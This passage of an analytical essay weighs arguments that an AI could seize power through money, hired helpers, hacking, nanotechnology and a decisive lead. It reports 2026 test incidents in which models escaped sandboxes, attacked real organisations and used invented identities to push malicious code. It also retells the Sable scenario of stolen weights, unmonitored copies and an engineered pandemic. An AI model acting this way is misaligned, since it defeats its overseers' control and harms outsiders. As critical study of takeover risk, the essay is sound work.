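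People may also give AI systems control of their money. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use financial tools. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an AI carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. AISI did not check whether the interfaces worked as their publishers claimed. If they do, an AI that uses one does not need to pass an identity check, because its owner already has. The owner can still read the bank statements, and the AI can spend only what the owner has.

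### Human helpers

Bostrom thought in 2003 that even an isolated system might persuade people to release it, and a program on the Internet can try to persuade many more people.

Ord argued that words are enough to gain physical power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan conquered by convincing millions of others to fight for them, not by their own strength. But his examples include only people who succeeded. Many gifted speakers have wanted power and never got it, and those who did usually had an army, a party or a crisis to help them. History shows that persuasion can bring enormous power in the right conditions, but not that a sufficiently persuasive speaker can rely on getting it.

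For many purposes a program could hire people instead of recruiting followers. People paid to rent an office or receive a parcel would have no particular reason to ask who the client was. Tasks that people would refuse if they understood them are harder. Suppose that one person in a thousand would help with something obviously criminal. A program that asked a million people would gain a thousand helpers, but 999,000 people would refuse. If one in 10,000 of those who refused told the police, the police would receive about a hundred reports. A program could choose more carefully whom to ask, but it would first have to learn a lot about them.

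AISI has tested how well models persuade people in conversation. Larger models changed people's political attitudes more than smaller ones did, and training a model to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. These experiments measured opinions, and getting someone to break the law or betray an employer is much harder than changing their answer on a questionnaire. AISI also found that people who looked up political issues with AI ended up no more misinformed than people who searched the Internet themselves.

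People who would not be persuaded by argument might still help a program because they are attached to it. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction during the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. When a popular companion service went down, users posted in its online forum at more than thirty times the normal rate, and many described anxiety or disrupted sleep. A program that people already trusted would recruit helpers more easily than one that had to write to strangers. However, distress at losing a companion is weak evidence that someone would commit a crime for it.

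### Access to other people's systems

Yudkowsky's five-minute takeover, Bostrom's hacking superpower and Ord's botnet all depend on poor network security. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete security tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. In early 2023, models working alone could complete security tasks that would take a human expert under ten minutes. By mid-2025 they could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour, and AISI estimated that the length of task they could complete was doubling at least every eight months. In 2026 AISI reported that it had been doubling every few months and that the pace had increased.

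Defenders can use AI too. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair the flaws it found (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Defenders also have the advantage of being able to search their own software before they release it. But users have to install the repairs, and many are slow to do so, as the owners of the computers that Slammer infected were.

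Human attackers have limited time and tend to exploit the most profitable flaws. A program with a lot of computing power might use flaws that criminals ignore. But many recorded flaws are in little-used software or give an attacker very little, however clever the attacker is.

### Intelligence without information

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the assumption behind Bostrom's whole list. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over the physical world. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared and had no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer would be to a person as a person is to a mouse, as Bostrom thought, or might be more like an elephant compared with a mouse.

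People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but they could not have built a power station because they lacked the knowledge that later generations gathered. This supports Davis's view that intelligence alone does not bring power. Lacking knowledge is less of an obstacle for an AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, since it starts with much of what people know. The AI would still lack particular information, such as which computer controls a certain pump or what that computer's password is.

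A random password of twelve letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, counting capital and small letters separately. At a billion guesses per second, finding it would take about 51,000 years on average, and intelligence would not improve the guesses. An intelligent attacker would instead try to deceive the owner or find a mistake in the software. Intelligence helps a program choose what to find out, but both methods still require contact with real people or machines, which takes time and can leave traces.

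Encryption is a partial exception, because its security often depends on the belief that some mathematical problem is hard, and better mathematics can show that it is not. Encryption protects bank transfers as well as computers, so a program that broke a widely used system could gain both money and access through the same discovery.

### What AI systems did on the open Internet in 2026

In 2026, several AI systems acted against real organisations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models had used a software flaw to reach the Internet. OpenAI had removed their usual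 safeguards for the test.

Other models did not need to escape to reach real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to such systems because a testing partner's environment was misconfigured. Anthropic later counted four such incidents, and a search of its other test records found nothing as severe. The incidents are good evidence that Claude can break into real computers, but because the testers had told it that it was in a simulation without Internet access, it is hard to infer what it would do knowingly. Scientific American reported a similar case at Meta, where a model with accidental Internet access exploited a flaw at another company.

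AISI had allowed Internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs on exercises such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. In ten runs, a model took action on the Internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

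In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure environment. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, a small example of a resource outlasting the run in which an AI acquired it.

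AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th and stopped all the runs within an hour, but nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at the different organisations had in common that "they weren't being monitored".

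The test may have encouraged the behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. This does not fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the model went beyond the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve it properly.

In October, AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake of taking a simulated target for a real one. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real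 people* reported that telling the model the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

Models differ widely in this respect. According to Kumari, when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The 83 percent applies only to replays from that point. In the original test, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 showed them most strongly.

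In another incident in September, an OpenAI system being trained in an environment that should have had no Internet access got onto the web and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and resumed it on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that this training now takes place without live Internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out.

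These tests are a good example of defenders using AI, but their results are also a warning. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging, and its agents found flaws in almost all of those services that gave them limited Internet access. Engadget reported that agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a hidden way to communicate with each other. OpenAI found the flaws before another model used them, and it disclosed and fixed them. However, it had also believed that its earlier environment was closed.

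Access to other people's systems is the only one of the four resources that AI systems have so far clearly obtained outside a simulation, and they did so in a handful of tests with safeguards off. The evidence that they can obtain computing power and money comes from simplified exercises, and the attempts to get human help that AISI described failed. A few break-ins and some leftover accounts are extremely far from control of global resources, and do not even amount to the criminal underworld Ord described, which has its own computers, income and staff.

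Even so, AI systems can now do at least some of the things in Ord's scenario, though he wrote in 2020 that none could do any of them. Getting a resource is easier than keeping it once people object. AISI ended its incident by stopping the runs, which worked because it controlled the computers the agents used. To survive such a shutdown, a program would have to copy itself to a machine its operators did not control and stay there, and this was the task the models of 2025 did worst.

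## From networks to physical power

A program with computers, money and helpers still has to act on the physical world before it can take control of it. The early writers expected it to use molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. In a short message to the Extropians mailing list on 25 May 2001, Yudkowsky described how a program might get this technology through a network.

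### Proteins by post

Another member, Spike Jones, had asked whether the computers of the day were too weak for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: making microsingularities* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that the Internet already held enough computing power for a mind beyond the human level. He added that two acquaintances preferred to call it "poorly defended" computing power. Commercial laboratories already made DNA to order and turned it into protein, so he argued that a machine that could "crack protein folding" could have Drexler's technology in three or four days by FedEx, or in one or two if it could spend millions of dollars unnoticed.

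A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the chain was one of the major unsolved problems of biology in 2001. Yudkowsky called his timetable slightly but not extremely optimistic.

His claim about computing power was reasonable by the estimates of the time. The Internet had about 110 million host computers in January 2001. If each ran at a thousand MIPS, Bostrom's figure for a good personal computer, together they performed about 10¹⁷ operations per second, which was his upper estimate for one human brain. But most home connections were very slow, so only work that splits into many independent pieces could have used much of this power.

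Yudkowsky also thought that either the computers of 2001 were enough for superintelligence and nanotechnology, or an AI on them would just "hum around" without any significant effect on society. Later AI has fallen between these outcomes. As Collier pointed out in *More Was Possible*, AI has spent plenty of time at levels of intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025.

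### The version of 2008

Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), answering the objection that a fast mind can act only as fast as the people who carry out its orders. He asked readers to imagine a human civilization locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through extremely slow alien tentacles. He argued that its people would devote all their ingenuity to finding the quickest way to build faster replacements. In this analogy, the civilization represents a mind a million times as fast as ours, like Vinge's prisoner, and the tentacles represent human workers.

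He outlined one possible way out:

1. The machine learns to design proteins that do particular jobs in a complex chemical process.
2. It emails its orders to commercial laboratories.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives someone into receiving the deliveries and mixing them.
4. The proteins form a very primitive machine that can take instructions from outside.
5. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the result is molecular nanotechnology.

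Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week after the machine solved protein folding. The goal was what he called "rapid infrastructure", tools that act on the physical world on a large scale and at the machine's own speed.

He qualified this account more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, even if readers find it more convincing. A machine that could think for about 19,000 years in one week would presumably find a better plan than his. If one approach was blocked, it would try another, as a hacker combines several small flaws to take over a computer.

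If ten independent plans each had a 10 percent chance of working, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one works. This calculation fails if all the plans need the same thing, such as a tiny machine that copies itself and follows instructions, because they would all fail if nobody could make one.

The argument also assumes that the mind would run very fast. By Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, running one human-like mind a million times faster than a human takes 10²⁰ operations per second, about a thousand times the capacity of the whole Internet in 2001. A hundred thousand of the chips that AI companies were buying in 2024 reach that figure on paper, but a single train of thought does not speed up in proportion to the number of chips.

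### What AlphaFold tested

Scientists have since largely solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold, which Yudkowsky's post treated as the main obstacle. In late 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international competition about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Computer scientists had proved in the 1990s that simplified versions of the folding problem are extremely hard in the worst case, but natural proteins turned out to be easier. By 2022 AlphaFold's public database held more than 200 million predicted structures. Molecular manufacturing has not followed in the six years since the competition.

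This refutes the 2001 post as Yudkowsky wrote it, because he assumed that once folding was solved, the only remaining delay would be waiting for deliveries. The machine in the 2008 chapter must also design new proteins for chosen roles. Researchers have made progress on that too. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers, was honored for designing proteins by computer, and newer AI programs design proteins that attach to a chosen target. But designing a protein that does one job is much easier than designing a set of proteins that work together as a programmable builder.

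AlphaFold does not refute the claim about superintelligence. It is a specialised program that makes no plans, and a mind that could do thousands of years of thinking in a week might find the remaining steps easy. Even so, its success should lower confidence in the timetable. Yudkowsky had named the step he thought was hard, and after scientists solved it, most of the difficulty remained. His estimate of a few days relied on the same judgement about which steps were hard.

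Ordering the proteins and hiring someone to open the parcel are the most ordinary parts of the plan. Laboratories place such orders every day, although many DNA suppliers now check their customers and orders, which adds a risk of discovery. But nobody has come close to getting from proteins in a test tube to a machine that builds better machines.

### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley, a winner of the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought this step was impossible for the machines Drexler described. In his September 2001 article, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. These fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

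The two men continued the argument in four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced to readers of a chemists' magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that his proposals had never included such fingers. He said his machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react, much as enzymes do, and as ribosomes do when they build a cell's proteins from genetic instructions.

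Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they do it in water. They cannot make anything unstable in water, and biology has never made steel, copper or a silicon crystal. A machine with these limits could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring molecules together, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last reply, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would be reliable.

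Smalley overstated his case about water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents containing hardly any water. In a June 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist who had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

But a weak objection to Drexler's factories is not evidence that they would work. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the National Research Council examined whether manufacturing with molecular precision is feasible. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found that experiments to support predictions about the reliability of such systems did not appear to exist, and it called for some. Nobody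 has built an assembler in the twenty years since.

Yudkowsky's plan starts with proteins in water, where both men agreed that precise construction is possible, so the dispute affects it less than it seems to. Smalley's objection applies to the later stage, when the machines move on to stronger materials. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that although ribosomes make only proteins, some of those proteins make bone or wood, and others might make tools that handle single atoms. Evolution probably would not have found such a tool, because a partial version is useless to an organism, but an engineer could design the complete tool from the start.

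That is a good reason not to treat biology as the limit of what is possible, but it does not show how to go beyond it. If Smalley was right about silicon and copper, a machine might gain a great deal of destructive power from biology and still be unable to make its own computer chips.

### Forty doublings

A parcel holds far less matter than an army or a power station needs. This objection would be decisive if the machinery could not copy itself. Yudkowsky cited Drexler's calculation that a molecular arm could perform more than a million operations per second. At a million operations per second, adding one atom each time, a single arm would take about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. But it could build a machine of a billion atoms, perhaps a copy of the arm and its surroundings, in 1,000 seconds.

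The size of the parcel hardly matters if its contents can copy themselves. One gram becomes a million tonnes in 40 doublings, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion and a million tonnes is a trillion grams. Starting with a milligram adds only ten doublings. The outcome depends much more on whether a suitable self-copier exists and how fast it doubles.

| Time per doubling | Example | One gram to a million tonnes |
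|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Factories of the kind Drexler proposed | 40 hours |
| 10 to 20 hours | Many kinds of algae | 17 to 33 days |
| 1 week | None | 40 weeks |
| 1 year | None | 40 years |

Yudkowsky and Soares use algae as proof that tiny solar-powered factories can copy themselves. The table shows only the arithmetic of doubling, without the limits that algae face. Algae have been able to double this quickly for over a billion years, but they run out of light or nutrients, or animals eat them.

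An artificial copier would need energy too. Turning carbon dioxide from the air into solid carbon takes about 33 megajoules per kilogram, even with perfect efficiency. At one doubling per hour, the last of the 40 doublings would need about 4.6 trillion watts. This is more than the world's average electricity output, and equals all the sunlight falling on some 23,000 square kilometres, about the area of New Jersey. Growth would have to slow before then, and people would see it. This is only limited reassurance, because 30 doublings would already produce a thousand tonnes.

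### Waiting for experiments

Even a very intelligent designer has to find out whether a design works. *Contra EY*, an online essay, argues that an AI depends on imperfect human hands for its research until it has built its tiny machines, and that a new kind of engineering takes thirty years or more to develop, however clever the AI is. The first argument is stronger than the second, because the thirty-year figure comes from projects in which people also did the thinking and raised the money, which makes it a poor estimate for a machine that thinks much faster.

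Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on their book's website. They agree that, as in AI research, the steps that cannot be sped up limit the speed of the whole process. But they think a superintelligence could reduce the waiting by getting more out of existing data, running many tests at once, inventing quicker tests, or building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

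Their examples are weaker than the general point. One is the Human Genome Project, which took thirteen years instead of the expected fifteen, a saving of 13 percent, because its scientists kept improving their methods. Another is Einstein, who did not have to wait eight years for a solar eclipse to confirm his theory of gravity because it already explained the orbit of Mercury. But he used data that astronomers had spent centuries collecting, and a designer of new molecular machines would have much less data to work from.

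Yudkowsky's 2008 timetable leaves almost no room for mistakes. He mentioned laboratories that boasted of delivery within 72 hours, so a week allows two consecutive deliveries. At that pace, a design that needed a hundred rounds of testing would take 300 days, even if the machine thought instantly. Parallel tests reduce the number of rounds only when the machine knows in advance what to test.

Claims that a superintelligence would need days or decades to develop something like nanotechnology are still guesses, because few people have tried to work out how long it would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something as dramatic, within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs will greatly outperform human experts,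 but it points out that almost nobody has estimated how hard particular technologies are to build. It suggests asking whether a billion AIs as good as the top human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, because if they could, a billion cleverer ones could too.

### The story of Sable

Later versions of the argument rely much less on nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* still calls it, or something at least as powerful, the most likely way for a superintelligence to win, but says the argument does not need it. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI first gains power by slower means. SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the story in detail.

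In the Sable scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book compares this to fourteen thousand years of human thinking. Sable realises it could achieve more without its restrictions and arranges its thoughts so that further training will pass its plan on to later copies. Customers install these copies on their own networks. The copies steal the model's weights, get 2,000 processors through theft, fraud or blackmail, and start an unmonitored copy on them.

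Sable first acts in the physical world through people. It befriends lonely users, earns wages as a remote freelancer with a fake face, and influences lobbyists. A human intermediary sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Sable also bribes researchers, promotes automated laboratories and software that gives AI a role in running them, and sabotages rival companies.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Sable does not kill everyone at this stage because it needs people to maintain the data centres. It engineers a disease that only AI can keep under control. Governments and companies give AI every processor they have, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead workers. Sable understands itself well enough to become a superintelligence only after three years. It then develops nanotechnology in about a week.

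The later scenario keeps the week from the 2008 chapter but places it after the machine has taken over most of the economy, when robots can do the laboratory work. The details are illustrations, and only the ending is a prediction.

Reviewers disliked the story for different reasons. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. Collier found some elements plausible but mocked the tiny machines "with the strength of diamond", and complained that the book hardly defends the sudden jump in ability the story depends on. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought the new technology that lets one mind think across all those processors at once had been invented to make one AI suddenly dangerous.

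AI in Context's video of the story replaces this invention with many separate copies of a model much like present ones, which shows that the story does not need the invention. The story is still fiction, but this change makes it easier to connect to real AI.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objected that Sable overcomes every obstacle while society fails to notice the danger. Galvanic does no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's attacks on human hackers. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would block several of its moves. He accepted that a superintelligence might speed up research enormously but doubted that tiny self-copying factories would be easy to develop, especially for an AI only moderately above human level. The AISI incident of July 2026 partly supports him, since staff noticed the agents and stopped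 them, though only on computers that AISI controlled.

Alexander's own criticism makes the danger look less dramatic but harder to avoid. He expects investors to compete to build automated factories for AI, and companies to put it in charge of more and more of the economy because that makes money. An AI that gains physical power this way doesn't need a barn or a disease, only to stay useful and hide any goals its owners would object to. This scenario fits how companies have treated AI so far better than Sable's burglaries do, but it takes as long as building the factories.

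### Robots, laboratories and human labour in 2026

Automated laboratories already let AI systems run experiments, within narrow limits. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and heat powders, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists concluded that its software had misread the measurements and that it had probably made no new materials. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned more than 30,000 small experiments in a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 percent. People still prepared the materials and loaded the machines.

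Robots are further from replacing workers in general. Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of which repeat a few movements in a workspace built around them. Humanoid robots could use tools and buildings made for people, but by most estimates manufacturers shipped fewer than 20,000 in 2025, mainly for research, demonstrations and simple handling work.

Going from 20,000 humanoid robots to a billion takes about 16 doublings, or 16 years if the number doubles every year and four if it doubles every three months. A superintelligence that did not maintain schools or restaurants might need only a hundred million robots, which would take about three fewer doublings. These estimates assume that the robots can do the work. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues that greatly increasing the output of an advanced product also requires increasing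 the output of all its components, and that anything people have to plan, approve or move is slow.

Electricity would be the most urgent need. People fuel power stations, repair lines and replace failed equipment, and without them most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. In the longer run, power may be among the easier things to automate. Epoch AI cites work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that robots could build and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. At three weeks per doubling, one megawatt would become a gigawatt in about seven months. But Binder assumed abundant robot labour, which is not available in 2026.

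Chips are the opposite case, since a machine could go without new ones for years but would find them very hard to make. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded about 220 failures of processors or their memory among 16,384 processors in 54 days. That is about 9 percent a year. At that rate, half the processors would last more than seven years even if every failure were permanent. Making replacements requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, has about 5,000 suppliers, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needed more than three years to get its first factory in Arizona into production.

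Without nanotechnology, a machine that appeared in 2026 would probably depend on human labour for at least several years, and perhaps for more than a decade to make new chips. Faster robots or AI-run factory design could shorten that period, and a working self-replicator could make the estimate irrelevant.

A machine would need much less just to survive. The 2,000 processors in the Sable story would draw about two megawatts, which a solar farm of some 20 hectares with batteries could supply. A few paid technicians could keep the site running without knowing what the computers were for. A machine's dependence on human labour therefore lets people stop it only if they know which computers it is using and are willing to stop working for it.

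## Whether one system could overcome all opposition

The fourth premise is that people who find such a machine and try to stop it would fail. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled" and able to bring about almost any outcome. His reasons, superior planning and superior technology, explain why it might defeat people, but not why it would defeat a second machine that another company finished a few months later. For that he needed an argument about timing, which he supplied in later work.

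### Singletons and decisive advantages

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed almost unnoticeable. Even a moral code could qualify if it required people to favour those who followed it and spread to everyone as a result.

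Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, since it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states cannot solve together. But it also makes a whole civilization depend on one agency. When a single state ruins its economy, its citizens can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and their success gives reformers a model. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so it faces none of these pressures, and Bostrom thought it might last for ever if surveillance and mind control prevented challenges from within.

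He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and cited the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence for a sudden takeover by a machine, because it took thousands of years. United Nations membership has also grown from 51 states in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up.

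An agent would need a decisive strategic advantage to make itself a singleton by force. Bostrom's 2014 book defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary by the AI researcher Katja Grace (KatjaGrace, 2014). The level required rises over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. But the advantage need not last long. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how whoever held the advantage could use it to stop every other AI programme by force, after which no rival could catch up.

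An agent may also choose not to use a great advantage. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world. An attempt might have failed, since the Soviet Union, as a participant in the discussion of Grace's summary pointed out, had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. A government facing equal chances of world supremacy and destruction would probably decline the gamble, but a machine whose only goal was to maximize the expected number of paperclips might accept it.

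Participants in the same discussion argued about Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Epidemics and large numbers of local allies helped them, so superior technology was not the only reason they won. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, replied that a machine could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was following its advice. This is a fair answer about allies, but the Aztecs and Incas had never met anything like the Spaniards, whereas people in 2026 have had years of warning and have AI systems of their own.

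### Two projects six months apart

The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast the field is moving. If project A is six months ahead of project B and ability doubles every two years, A is 2^0.25, or about 1.2, times as capable as B. Suppose A then reaches the point where AI speeds up its own development, and its ability starts to double every month. When B reaches the same point six months later, A's ability has doubled six times, making it 64 times as capable as B.

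*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an online essay, compares competing AI projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The gap in time stays the same, but the distance between the cars grows. Shared ideas change this, because they act like a wind that pushes both cars at once.

| Growth once A's takeoff begins | A's lead in ability after six months | A's lead in time |
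|---|---|---|
| No takeoff: doubling every two years | 1.2 times | 6 months |
| Doubling every month, A keeps everything secret | 64 times | 6 months |
| Doubling every month, B can use 90% of A's progress | 1.8 times | 26 days |
| Doubling every month, B can use all of A's progress | 1.2 times | 8 days |

In the 90 percent row, A gains six doublings in six months and B gains 5.4, so the gap widens only from a quarter of a doubling to 0.85. Fast growth therefore gives A little advantage unless A can keep its methods to itself or the takeoff is so short that B has no time to copy them. If A went from human level to superintelligence in a few days, as Bostrom thought possible, B would still be near human level when A finished.

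Even a 64-fold lead may not be enough to dominate the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a reply to Grace's summary, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That is just over 13 doublings, so a secret six-month lead would be enough only if ability doubled about every two weeks. His argument is much weaker now, because the largest AI companies spend about a hundred times as much as his imaginary team and would need only a hundredfold gain.

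Output may also be the wrong measure. Another participant objected that a project could concentrate on overpowering the world's armies, or could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company would be to seize theirs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a small lead in AI may bring no decisive advantage, particularly if military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that rivals can interfere with a project if they see early on that it will give its owner military dominance.

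These objections are strong when a company or government builds its lead openly, but weaker when a machine hides its abilities. They fail if a single invention, such as self-copying nanomachines, decides the contest, because a lead of a few days could then be enough.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts in which the two argued about these questions on a shared blog in late 2008. "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. Both men agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 percent.

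Hanson argued from economic history that growth had jumped to a faster rate about four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought another jump might come within a century, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. He too expected very fast growth, then, but he did not expect one project to capture all of it. The first living things seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but the winners from farming and industry were much less dominant, mainly because useful knowledge leaked to others.

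Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in the most powerful technology of the century and a plan for improving itself, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

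Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions had done little to help him invent faster, whereas an AI could improve its own mind. He cited as precedents the first self-copying molecule and the human brain, whose gains did not spread to their competitors. He also expected AIs of different designs to have trouble exchanging knowledge, because each would store even its concept of an apple in its own internal format. He added that an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the Internet could then defend them against other AIs.

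They also disagreed about how much growth the scenario required. Hanson put it at more than twenty powers of ten, or sixty doublings, in about a week, which is one doubling every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might take years to reach a critical point and would then need two to six powers of ten to get to nanotechnology. He added that even a two-year takeoff would support his argument. Six powers of ten in two years is one doubling about every five weeks, which is much easier to believe. But a takeoff that slow weakens the case for a single winner, because rivals would have two years to copy, steal or catch up. Self-improvement does not restore that case, because a rival a few months behind would also be improving itself.

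Later developments in AI have counted against both men's views on how to build it. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky recalled answering "emphatically not" when asked whether he was using neural networks. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that acquired much of their knowledge from raw text.

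Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has given up his main position. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes Hanson's view that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". Language models count against this, since the same training made them better at translation, programming and mathematics together. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. After three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games, it had surpassed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task. Collier found that roughly the first two thirds of Yudkowsky's 2025 book tell the same basic story as the blog posts and papers of 2005 to 2008.

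### The leading laboratories in 2026

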